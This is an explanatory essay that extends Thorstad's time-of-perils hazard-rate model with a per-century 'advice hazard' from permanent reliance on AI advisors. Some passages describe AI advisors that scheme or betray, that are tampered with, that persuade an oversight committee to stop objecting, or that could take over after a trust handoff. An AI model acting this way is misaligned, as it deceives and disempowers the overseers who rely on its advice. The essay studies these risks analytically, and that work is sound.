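# Hazard-rate models of permanent civilizational dependence on AI advice

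## Time-of-perils calculations and where AI advice enters them

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The time of perils hypothesis holds that the risk of such a catastrophe is high now, mainly because of new technology, but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives this period. Many people who study existential catastrophes believe this hypothesis. It matters most to longtermists, who hold roughly that the best thing people can do today is to benefit their far-future descendants. Some longtermists expect advanced AI to lower the risk by giving civilization far better advice on its most serious decisions. Their view raises the question of how much relying on that advice forever would itself add to the risk.

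The *hazard rate* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given period, provided it has not happened before. The *survival probability* is the chance of getting through a given number of periods without the catastrophe, which is the product of (1 − hazard) over those periods. If the hazard is 20% per century, humanity has an 80% chance of getting through one century, 64% of getting through two and about 51% of getting through three. The hazard in the second century is still 20%, but the chance, seen from today, that the catastrophe happens in that century is 16%, because there is a 20% chance that it will already have happened.

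*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving each century, and each century it survives is worth v, the next two centuries have an expected value of 0.8v + 0.64v = 1.44v.

### The Simple Model

Toby Ord, a philosopher, and Thomas Adamczewski carried that sum on without end. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, calls the result the Simple Model. It assumes that every century is worth the same v and carries the same risk r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so that nothing of value comes after it. The future is then worth

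v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

At r = 20% this comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of value for humanity's whole future. At r = 0.1% it comes to 999v.

Thorstad picks 20% for concreteness, which is close to some well-known guesses. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for human extinction by the same date. Nobody has measured these risks. The 20% and the other example values below are illustrations, not estimates.

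Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, and leaves the risk in every later century unchanged. In the Simple Model, that action is worth exactly fv, whatever r is. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1−r)/r for the future after it, which add up to v/r. Multiplying fr by v/r gives fv. When r is higher, the action removes more risk but the future it protects is worth less, and the two effects cancel. For example, if r is 20% and f is 10%, the risk falls to 18% and the future's value rises from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v.

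That is an awkward result for anyone who thinks both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad tries several repairs on the pessimist's behalf:

- Counting percentage points instead of fractions makes matters worse, because a cut of one point is then worth less the higher the starting risk.
- Letting the value of centuries grow helps somewhat. If the nth century from now is worth n times the present one, the same 10% cut is worth 0.5v at r = 20%; if it is worth n² times as much, 4.5v.
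- An action that lowers the risk by 10% in *every* century, forever, is worth only about 0.56v. Even a 90% cut in every century gets no further than 45v.

What does rescue the pessimist is a future in which the risk itself collapses.

### Thorstad's time-of-perils model

Let the perilous period last N centuries, each with risk r, and let the risk then drop to a much lower level, r_l, and stay there. A future that starts after the perils is just the Simple Model with a smaller risk, so its value is V_safe = v(1−r_l)/r_l. Thorstad derives the value of cutting this century's risk by the fraction f:

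fv[1 − (1−r)^N] + r(1−r)^(N−1) · f · V_safe

The first part is the gain within the perilous centuries. It can never exceed v, and in practice it is tiny. Thorstad calls the second part the crucial factor. In it, the product of r and f is the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1−r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries, which the action does not improve. V_safe is the value of the future after those centuries.

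With r = 20%, N = 2 and f = 10%, the action adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity must then survive one more perilous century, at 80%, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points, from 64% to 65.6%. The action is therefore worth 0.016 of V_safe, plus a negligible 0.036v from the first part. Thorstad's table gives the totals for r = 20% and f = 10%:

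| Later risk per century (r_l) | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

One sentence of the working paper mistakenly attaches the 160v to a later risk of 0.1%, though the table is right. The same sentence also appears in the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward*, which Thorstad prepared for the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. At a later risk of 0.1%, V_safe is 999v, and 0.016 of that is 16v. Reaching 160v requires a later risk of 0.01%, which makes V_safe 9,999v. Readers who rely on the sentence will overestimate tenfold the later risk that civilization can tolerate for the same value.

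The table shows that reducing risk is worth much less when the perilous period is long. The journal draft illustrates this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, with a long and happy life to follow. That person has every reason to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to make the time pleasant.

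Reading down the table matters more for the present question because, once the perilous period is short, nearly all the remaining room to increase the action's value comes from lowering r_l. Shortening the period from two centuries to one would multiply the crucial factor by only 1.25. Eliminating this century's risk, instead of cutting it by a tenth, would multiply the action's value by ten, but no larger cut is possible. Lowering r_l has no such limit, since V_safe is close to v/r_l and each tenfold fall in later risk therefore makes the action about ten times as valuable. But r_l has to be very low. A later risk of 1% per century is a twentieth of the risk in the perilous period, yet it leaves the action worth only 1.6v. In a forum post for the Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad says that the later risk has to drop towards something like 0.01%, which is a two-thousandfold fall from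 20%.

A commenter on the forum post objected to holding r_l constant, because a steady 0.01% per century leaves practically no chance of surviving ten billion years. The commenter found this absurd, given how far engineers have reduced the failure rates of aircraft and computers. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's similar argument that, with so much uncertainty, it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving a billion years. A constant hazard of 0.01% per century implies a very low one. This seems a fair complaint about the model as a forecast. How much it matters depends on whether something keeps the later hazard from falling further, as permanent reliance on a fallible advisor might.

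### Thorstad's treatment of AI

The time of perils hypothesis needs some mechanism that makes the risk fall quickly and very far. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has given humanity new means of destroying itself. Technology will go on advancing, so at first sight the same reasoning implies more risk later.

Thorstad finds the mechanisms that do not involve AI too weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser by acquiring virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that several nations already hold at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world could enlarge the group each of them protects at most twentyfold. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk for the next century at one in six and all natural risk at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad thinks the best argument available is probably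 Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic growth model, in which a society that grows richer cares less about further consumption and spends more on safety, until the risk heads towards zero. His main objection is that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the pessimists fear technology.

Thorstad discusses AI, the mechanism many longtermists have in mind, only in a footnote. He mentions the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but sets it aside because it raises questions too difficult to address in the space of a paper. The penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* contains the same footnote. His later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), is about errors in calculating the value of risk reduction. According to *Summary*, a digest of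 the working-paper version, Thorstad broadly assumes in that paper that humanity is not in a time of perils, which leaves no later period for AI to make safe.

He acknowledges the consequence of this omission in the Global Priorities Institute post, writing that if the other mechanisms fail, the story about superintelligence becomes more important, and so does getting it right. His result is therefore conditional. It shows how low the later risk must fall and that several familiar mechanisms would not lower it that far, but it does not rule out that AI could.

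### What AI advice is supposed to do, and the term it adds

Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* describes AI advisors that people trust, and that deserve the trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true. The advisors share enough of those methods that different advisors and their users can rely on one another's reasoning. They would spot existential risks, possibly including those from superintelligent AI, and make it easier for people to act together. In one scenario, nearly everyone consults a good advisor and knows that everyone else does too, so a worldwide majority can form against a reckless project and its members can know they are a majority. In another, rival governments get the same sound account of their strategic position and can find agreements that leave all of them better off.

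Goldhaber writes about the years around an intelligence explosion (AI systems building better AI systems at an accelerating pace) and makes no claim about advice over thousands of centuries. But the idea is easy to extend. If good advice can help people find dangers and settle conflicts now, it could presumably keep doing so, and r_l would stay low for as long as the advice stayed good.

The new term comes from that last condition. Goldhaber explicitly assumes that the advisors produce good answers, and he lists reasons for doubt: people may be unable to check whether the advice is wise, the companies that build the systems may have incentives to slant it, and reliance may slide into the disempowerment of human decision makers. One can treat these problems as part of the general difficulty of getting through in a calculation that covers one century, but they need separate treatment in a calculation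 that runs forever. A civilization that follows AI advice on its gravest decisions, and has no workable way to stop, is exposed in every century to the chance that the advice is catastrophically wrong or shaped by hostile aims. Call the per-century probability of an existential catastrophe by that route the *advice hazard*, a, and the risk from everything else while the advice is in use the *background risk*, b. Good advice lowers b, but dependence on it adds a, and r_l has to include both.

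The advice hazard a is separate from the more familiar danger from AI, though the two are easy to confuse. Ord's estimate of about 10% for a catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century concerns the perilous period and belongs in r. The advice hazard begins in a world where that catastrophe did not happen and people came to trust the systems they had built.

Thorstad's paper gives an example of a safety measure that creates a hazard. He notes that leading pessimists worry about asteroids but oppose research into deflecting them. People would probably also use the technology for mining and war, and those uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Thorstad raises this against Aschenbrenner's assumption that more work on safety reliably reduces risk. AI advice is also a safety measure that carries a hazard, but on a much larger scale, because it would be protecting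 against nearly everything at once.

None of the models described so far has a separate term for this hazard. Ord and Adamczewski use a single r. Thorstad uses r and r_l, and r_l could include an advice hazard, but the model then can't show what happens when b falls and a does not. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk depends on consumption and safety spending, and no term represents a protector that might fail.

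The nearest thing to a treatment comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for which David Bernard took apart the AI-based case for the time of perils. In the version he examines, aligned AI is no threat to humanity "by definition", and it most likely deals with every other existential threat as well. He breaks the case into 18 premises, and the ninth is that aligned AI remains aligned indefinitely: nobody corrupts it, and its objectives never drift away from humanity's. So the worry is there, and Bernard says that it needs more in-depth research. It appears, however, as a premise that is either true or false, to which a reader assigns some credence once. (He illustrates how credences multiply: 75% in each of 18 independent premises leaves 0.56% for the conclusion. He also warns that such sums can mislead, since not every premise may be necessary and their truth is correlated.)

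Over a long future, a small hazard rate can reduce expected value far more than a single credence does. Someone who is 90% sure that the advice will stay good forever takes a tenth off the value of the later period, however long it is. A 0.1% chance of catastrophic failure in each century is a much smaller risk at first, but it compounds. With every other risk at zero, the chance that civilization survives falls to 90% after about 105 centuries and 37% after a thousand. After ten thousand centuries, roughly the expected length of the future behind the 160v in Thorstad's table, it is about one in 22,000.

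## Defining the catastrophe, the period and permanent dependence

The 0.1% in the last example is the probability of a specific event within a specific period, under a specific kind of reliance. Changing any of these can change the probability tenfold or more, so a modeller has to define all three before choosing a number.

Neighbouring fields use "hazard" and "catastrophe" differently. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which follows the usual vocabulary of risk management, a hazard is a potential source of harm, not a probability, and a catastrophe can mean several million deaths. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to deploy, gives thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Most disasters of those sizes would not be existential,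 so an estimate of their probability is too high to use as the advice hazard a.

### Misadvice, betrayal and tampering

An AI advisor may give wrong advice in good faith, which is *catastrophic misadvice*. It may also have aims that conflict with those of the people it advises, or someone may have tampered with it so that its advice serves the tamperer. The last two cases are both *betrayal* to the people advised, but different precautions work against each.

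*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between these failures. It mostly assumes that the AIs are not scheming (secretly working towards ends of their own), and that nobody has poisoned their training data or hijacked them. The remaining concern is that even well-intentioned AIs may not be wise and competent enough for work that people cannot check, such as choosing a strategy when it will take years to learn whether it was right.

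These may not rise and fall together, though a modeller who uses a single number for all of them assumes that they do. Greater competence should reduce misadvice, unless the questions get harder at the same rate. But Redwood Research expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme, and recommends deferring at first only to AIs slightly above the minimum capability for the job. Tampering depends on who can reach the system and what they would gain. The more of the world follows one advisor, the more a tamperer gains by controlling it, however wise it is.

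Some cases fall between these kinds. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, compares an AI to a candidate for chief executive of a nonprofit who would never lie to the board or resist dismissal, but who has different values and a greater appetite for risk. Hiring that candidate could still end badly. Advice from such an AI probably belongs with misadvice, since the AI hides nothing. Which category is chosen matters less than using it consistently and not counting the case twice.

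### From bad advice to catastrophe

Bad advice does not cause a catastrophe by itself. The advice has to be wrong, people have to follow it, nobody must catch the error in time, and civilization must be unable to recover. The probability of all four is

P(advice is wrong) × P(people follow it) × P(nobody catches the error) × P(civilization cannot recover)

where each probability is conditional on everything to its left having happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that for one grave decision the four values are 2%, 50%, 10% and 1%. Their product is 1 in 100,000.

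*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses a similar chain for extinction risks in general. A disaster has to start, reach global scale and then reach everyone, and humanity can block it at each stage by prevention, response or resilience. The probabilities of the stages multiply, so halving any one of them halves the total probability, as the EA Forum's *Defense in depth* points out. In the example, halving the chance of failing to recover, from 1% to 0.5%, reduces the risk as much as halving the chance of wrong advice, from 2% to 1%.

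The conditions are easy to neglect. An honest advisor's mistakes fall more or less at random, and some will be obvious, but a treacherous advisor can wait for a decision on which people will believe it and will not recover. Suppose it gives treacherous advice on one decision in 20,000, which is 400 times less often than the honest advisor is wrong. If people follow that advice 80% of the time, miss the treachery half the time, and cannot recover in half of the remaining cases, the product is again 1 in 100,000. Where both failures are possible, the model has to add their probabilities. The examples below use a total of 1 in 100,000 per decision, whatever the mixture of failures.

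Dependence also raises the two middle values in the chain. In one ending of AI 2027, a committee formally oversees an AI that makes nearly all the important decisions. Whenever members objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong and persuaded them, so they have stopped objecting and now practically always follow its advice. If everyone who might catch an error also consults the same AI, or another with the same flaw, nobody catches it. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault makes several advisors fail together. With both middle values at 100%, the product rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, even though the advice is no worse than before.

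The chain helps with a problem Ord described in an interview with Andy Fitch. Measuring a 1% chance by experiment might take at least a thousand trials, he said, and nobody can run trials of existential catastrophes. But people can observe how often an advisor is wrong about less serious matters, how often its users follow its wrong advice, and how many errors they catch. Those rates may not hold for the gravest decisions, and the probability of failing to recover still can't be measured this way.

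### The handover is a step and reliance is a state

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines them, a *state risk* comes from being in some condition, and the total risk grows with the time spent in it. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new condition, and the total risk does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

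AI is the standard example of a step risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats the creation of superintelligence as a single spike in risk. He says existential risk probably stops accumulating afterwards, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence prevents all others. His aligned system, like the one in the argument that Bernard examined, is harmless by definition, but we would still need to know whether a particular system meets that definition and will still meet it in a thousand years. The first handover to AI is a step, so its risk belongs in r, while a is the risk of being in the state of reliance that follows.

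Published models allow for a continuing hazard. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), extinction risk can build up gradually in the background of a world run by transformative AI, and the hazard rate rises with consumption, though in one version only up to a ceiling. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a revision of the growth model that Thorstad criticised, makes state risk depend on the level of technology and transition risk depend on the speed of technological development. In its state-risk model, if technology stops advancing, the hazard stays above zero permanently and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

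New versions of the advisor complicate the division. Each replacement is a step, but if replacements never stop, their risk recurs for as long as the reliance lasts and belongs in a. A civilization that kept one version forever would avoid this risk but still face the risk of relying on that version. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of their paper, similarly argue that halting technological development is not safe if a risky technology already exists.

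Counting one failure as both a step and a state inflates the total risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the first advisor is treacherous from the start and will cause a catastrophe within the next ten centuries. A modeller can subtract 5% at the handover or spread the same risk over ten centuries at about 0.5% each. Either way, civilization has a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Doing both lowers the chance to about 90%. A worse mistake is to spread the risk but keep applying it after the ten centuries end. The chance of lasting a hundred centuries would then appear to be 60%, although it is 95% if this failure is the only risk.

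To avoid this, one can assign a failure to *a* if another century of reliance would make it more likely, and to *r* if the handover has already fixed its probability, even if the catastrophe comes much later.

### Choosing the clock

Thorstad's model uses a chance of catastrophe per century, but few of the ways advice could go wrong suit that period. Misadvice happens decision by decision, so a chance per decision fits it. A chance per generation of AI systems may suit betrayal by the AI better, because an AI's aims depend largely on how its developers trained it. A chance per year fits tampering by outsiders, who can keep trying for as long as they like.

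If the probability of catastrophe is p on each occasion, and there are n occasions in a century, the probability for the century is

a = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the world makes 40 world-level decisions a century, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.04% per century. That is about 4 in a million per year, or 8 in a million per generation of AI systems if a generation lasts two years. Multiplying p by n closely approximates the total risk when the numbers are this small, but overstates it when they are larger. For example, 40 decisions at 1% each carry a total risk of about 33%, while multiplying gives 40%.

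The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, so getting through one doesn't change the chance of catastrophe at the next. If instead one hidden flaw would spoil either all 40 decisions or none, the chance of catastrophe over the whole century is 1 in 100,000, the same as for a single decision. Shared flaws therefore lower the figure for the century if p is fixed. But they can also raise p when they affect whoever is supposed to check the advice. A modeller who accounts for only one of these effects may move the estimate in the wrong direction.

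The number of occasions in a century is also a guess. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical decade containing a century's worth of discoveries and inventions. If grave decisions arrived ten times as fast, there would be 400 in a century, and the hazard would be about 0.4%.

A similar conversion applies to safety standards for AI. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that the chance of catastrophe during a *deployment window*, the period a system is meant to operate, is below some threshold, and give 0.1% as an example. Extending the window requires a new assessment. If each window lasted a year and carried the full 0.1% risk, the probability of catastrophe over a century would be 9.5%. With ten-year windows, it would be 1%. These figures are for catastrophes much smaller than existential ones, and Clymer and colleagues recommend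 lower thresholds for more extreme outcomes. But even a limit that looks strict for one deployment can allow a large cumulative risk if a civilization renews it indefinitely.

The hazard and the value of the future have to be measured in the same unit of time. If the advice hazard were the only risk, 0.04% per century would make the future worth about 2,500 centuries of value. The equivalent hazard of 4 in a million per year would make it worth about 250,000 years of value, which is the same amount. Putting the yearly hazard into a formula that counts value by the century would overstate the future's value a hundredfold.

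### When reliance becomes permanent

*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a *trust handoff*, people put AIs in a position where the AIs could take over if they tried. In a *decision handoff*, AIs in practice decide the important questions, even if a human signs every order. The draft compares a decision handoff to the rule of a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will go to war.

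The trust handoff can come before people stop giving orders. In AI 2027, it comes around September 2027, when an AI that has been heavily involved in its own network security gets the job of designing its successor. Even in the ending where the AIs take over, politicians and company heads go on arguing and giving orders for months. The risks of betrayal and catastrophic misadvice therefore start at different dates, because the AIs can betray people from the trust handoff onwards, while misadvice requires people who act on it.

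A commenter on the draft suggested adding an "epistemic handoff". A president who makes every decision personally, but relies on briefings and analyses written by an AI, may have handed over more control than it seems. The idea is closely relevant here because a civilization can depend on advice without giving up any formal power.

Another commenter found the idea of a trust handoff unclear, because a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody would normally say that the shareholders had handed off trust to them. The draft treats both handoffs as matters of degree. A model can do the same by letting the hazard rise as reliance grows, though it is simpler to pick a starting date and test how much that choice affects the results.

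Redwood Research distinguishes full from partial deference. Under *full deference*, people trust the AIs with everything and could not contain them if they turned out hostile. Under *partial deference*, people may keep weak controls, do some kinds of work themselves, or defer on only some tasks. The degree of deference affects how many decisions count toward a, the advice hazard. If civilization follows AI advice on only 10 of its 40 grave decisions, a is 0.01% per century, and any risk from the other 30 belongs in b, the background risk.

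None of these distinctions concerns how long the reliance will last. Redwood Research hopes that even under full deference the AIs would remain *corrigible*, meaning that they would let some group of people correct them, and that people would keep control of long-run questions such as how to govern Earth. Full deference could then be temporary, while even partial deference could be permanent if, for example, people relied on AI only for defence against engineered pandemics but could no longer manage without it.

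The test for permanent dependence is therefore separate: whether people could stop relying on the advice and survive what followed. The AIs might prevent them from stopping, which is possible only after a trust handoff. People might also be free to stop but unable to do the work themselves, or bound to lose to rivals who kept their advisors. Redwood Research expects this kind of competition to make deference increasingly hard to avoid, and people could become dependent without choosing to. A legal right to switch the advisor off is little evidence that people could stop, because using it might return civilization to a risk of, say, 20% per century.

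### When something of value survives

Trammell and Aschenbrenner define a catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their models, as in the Simple Model, nothing of value follows one. But people can survive an existential catastrophe. Ord gave Fitch two examples, a ruined world whose people can never be more than foragers and a totalitarian regime that controls the globe and never falls. Bad advice could plausibly lead to either.

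Let s be the share of value that remains, so that each century after the catastrophe is worth sv instead of v. The expected loss from a single century's risk is then a(1−s) times the value of the future. If s is 10%, the loss is nine-tenths of what it would be under extinction. If s is negative, because life under the regime is worse than nothing, the loss is greater than under extinction.

The share s has to measure long-run value, not the number of people alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that his probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies, but he is asking what would be best for people who exist now. For a longtermist, s might stay close to 1 after a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and be close to zero under a permanent tyranny that killed almost nobody.

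Over many centuries, it also matters whether the survivors continue to depend on AI advice. Suppose the advice hazard a is 0.04% per century and the background risk is 0.01% per century. If a catastrophe caused by the advice leaves nothing of value, the future is worth about 2,000v. If s is instead 10%, and every later failure of the advice also leaves a tenth of the remaining value, then replacing a with a(1−s) is exactly right and the future is worth about 2,170v.

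If the survivors no longer depend on AI advice, and face the same background risk as before, the value is instead

V = (1−s)V_a + sV_0

where V_a is the value of the future if nothing survives such a catastrophe, here 2,000v, and V_0 is its value with no advice hazard at all, here 9,999v. The total is about 2,800v. A lasting regime that still consulted its advisor would be closer to the first case. Foragers would be closer to the second, although they would probably face a higher background risk, with no means of deflecting an asteroid.

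## Adding a constant advice hazard to the calculation

The simplest model assumes that nothing of value follows an existential catastrophe. Civilization starts relying on AI advice when the perilous period ends, and from then on the advice hazard a and the background risk b are the same in every century. Real hazards would probably change, but the constant case is easy to calculate and shows how much harm a small hazard can do even if it never grows.

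### The combined risk and the ceiling

Civilization gets through a later century only if the advice does not destroy it and nothing else does either. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of that is (1−b)(1−a), so the combined risk per century is

h = 1 − (1−b)(1−a) = a + b − ab

When the risks are small, the last term barely changes the total. With b at 0.01% and a at 0.1%, simple addition gives 0.11% and the exact figure is 0.10999%.

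The later future then follows the Simple Model with h in place of r, so it is worth (1−h)/h = 1/h − 1 centuries of value. Since h is never smaller than a, this is always less than 1/a centuries. If a is 0.1%, for example, the later future is worth less than 1,000 centuries, even if the advice eliminates every other danger.

The ceiling holds even if the two dangers are not independent. If they tended to occur in the same centuries, h would be lower than the formula gives but still at least a, because a is the probability of one of the ways the catastrophe can happen.

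### A worked example

The 160v in Thorstad's table is the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% when there are two perilous centuries at 20% each and the later risk is 0.01%. Treat that 0.01% as b, and add an advice hazard of 0.1%. Thorstad's time-of-perils formula then gives the new value in four steps:

1. Combine the later risks: h = 1 − 0.9999 × 0.999 = 0.0010999.
2. Find the value of the later future: (1−h)/h = 0.9989001/0.0010999, or about 908 centuries.
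3. Multiply by the extra chance of reaching it, which is still 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. This gives 14.53v.
4. Add the small gain within the perilous centuries, 0.1v × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.036v. The total is about 14.6v.

The same steps give the other rows of this table, where b is always 0.01%. Only the first row is Thorstad's, and the others extend his model.

| Advice hazard per century (a) | Combined risk (h) | Ceiling (1/a) | Value of the later future | Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk |
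|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | none | 9,999v | 160v |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 10,000v | 4,999v | 80v |
| 0.04% | 0.05% | 2,500v | 1,999v | 32v |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1,000v | 908v | 14.6v |
| 1% | 1.01% | 100v | 98v | 1.6v |

The advice hazard a divides the value by roughly (a+b)/b, so its effect depends on its size relative to b. An advice hazard equal to b halves the value, and one ten times as large divides it by 11. A hazard of 0.1% removes more than nine-tenths of the value of getting through the perilous period, even though it is far smaller than that period's 20% hazard. A longer perilous period would lower the value in every row, but the ratios between the rows would stay much the same as long as most of the value came from the later future.

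Once the advice hazard a is much larger than b, the hazard from other risks, reducing b further adds little value. With no advice hazard, cutting b from 0.01% to 0.001% would raise the value of the action from 160v to 1,600v. With a at 0.1%, the same cut raises it only from 14.6v to 15.9v.

The calculation also works backwards, from the value of the action to the maximum risk from advice. For the action to be worth at least 100v, the later future has to be worth at least about 6,250v, so the combined risk can be at most about 0.016% per century. Subtracting b leaves 0.006% per century for the advice. If civilization makes 40 grave decisions a century, the chance of catastrophe has to be below about 1 in 670,000 for each decision.

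Without the advice, b might be far above 0.01%, so the fall from 160v to 14.6v does not measure what civilization loses by relying on AI.

### When later centuries are worth more

Later centuries might be worth more than the present one, because more people might be alive, with longer and better lives. If the first century after the perils is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on, the later future is worth

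v(1−h)/h²

Thorstad derives this formula for a world with a single constant risk. The hazard now reduces expected value in two ways, because it shortens the expected future and the centuries it makes least likely are also the most valuable. Raising a from zero to 0.1% multiplies h by 11, which cuts the expected value of the later future about 121-fold, compared with 11-fold if every century had the same value.

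Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, adds a formula for cubic growth. Other modellers have used cubic growth for a civilization spreading through space, because the volume it can reach grows with the cube of time. Each extra power of growth puts another power of h in the denominator. With b at 0.01%, the advice hazard divides the value of the later future by these amounts:

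| Value of the nth later century | Division at a = 0.1% | Division at a = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| v | 11 | 102 |
| nv | 121 | 10,300 |
| n²v | 1,330 | 1.05 million |
| n³v | 14,700 | 106 million |

These losses are proportional. In absolute terms, growth makes the future more valuable whatever the hazard. With linear growth and a at 0.1%, the 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 13,200v, compared with 14.6v without growth and 1.6 million v with growth but no advice hazard. Growth also raises the ceiling from 1/a to 1/a².

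A commenter on Thorstad's forum post doubted that value would keep growing like this, arguing that a civilization that wanted more resources would expand very fast and then run out of room, so its value per century would level off. The effect on the result depends on when the growth stops. If value grows linearly for 100 centuries and then stays flat, an advice hazard of 0.1% divides the value of the later future by about 11.6, nearly the same as with no growth. If the growth lasts 10,000 centuries, the same hazard divides that value by 77.

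Endless exponential growth would remove the ceiling. Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value of the future is finite in the growth cases the report considers, provided the risk settles at some level above zero, but the proof does not cover value that grows by a fixed percentage forever. In the running example, with h at 0.11%, growth of just over 0.11% per century would make the sum infinite. Because that rate is extremely slow, the ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that growth eventually slows down. Muñoz Morán thinks there are good reasons to expect a limit, such as the finite amount of matter people can reach in an expanding universe.

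### Two meanings of "compounding"

People can mean two things when they say that a risk compounds. One is that a constant hazard makes the chance of survival shrink geometrically. At a = 0.1% per century, with no other risk, the chance of survival falls below half after 693 centuries, even though the advice is no more dangerous in the last century than in the first.

The other meaning is that the hazard itself grows, perhaps because people forget how to check the advice. This is a further assumption that needs its own evidence. If the hazard starts at 0.1% and rises by 1% of its current level each century, it reaches 14% by the 500th century. The chance of surviving all 500 centuries is then about 1 in 3 million, compared with 61% if the hazard stays constant.

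None of the figures in the two tables above assumes that the hazard grows.

### The dispute over cumulative and background risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the working-paper version of his 2024 article, argues that longtermists often neglect risks that recur. Two of the three mistakes matter here. (The other is to assume that the future population will be as large as its resources allow.)

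One mistake is to focus on *cumulative risk*, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a stretch of time, instead of *period risk*, the chance in each century. Thorstad's example is a 2013 calculation by Bostrom. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point should be worth a hundred million lives. That holds only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over all ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity needs a risk of less than two in a million per century. (Thorstad puts the figure at 1.6 in a million, but his equation gives 1.8.) An advice hazard of 0.04% per century is more than 200 times that limit, even with no other risk.

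The other mistake is to ignore *background risk*, which Thorstad uses to mean all the risks that an action leaves unchanged. For most actions, it would include a as well as b. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a 250-billion-dollar programme that would cut existential risk from biology by 1%, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% per century, the programme costs 12.5 cents for each year of life it saves. Thorstad then adds other risks to bring the total to 20% per century, and the cost rises to $50, or to $250 if the programme lowers biological risk in this century only. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. An advice hazard would similarly lower the value of any programme that did not reduce it, including programmes that the AI advisors recommended.

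Ord replied in the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that there only has to be some chance of the later risk falling, whether or not Bostrom's action lowers it. He thinks a chance of one in a million would be enough. He points out that very low risks do occur in nature, since the nautilus has survived for 500 million years. He similarly argues about the biology programme that if humanity had a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, its expected future would exceed the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

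This dispute is about the size of the later risk. The nautilus is some evidence about b, but it has never depended on an advisor, so its record is little evidence about a. One could still argue that a might be tiny and that most of the expected value lies in the cases where it is. That argument turns on how to calculate with an unknown hazard. If the standing hazard is 0.1%, the ceiling remains. Ord broadly agrees that a high risk in every period lowers the value of reducing the risk in one of them, and says he made this point in *The Precipice*.

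Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that a state of almost no existential risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy humanity before it reached that state. Together these chances divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by only about 100, so it remains astronomical. He thinks very advanced AI might well bring about this state by eliminating practically all risk of extinction for billions of years. That may be a reasonable hope for b, but as an answer to the advice hazard it assumes what it needs to show, that the AI doing the protecting is not itself a lasting danger.

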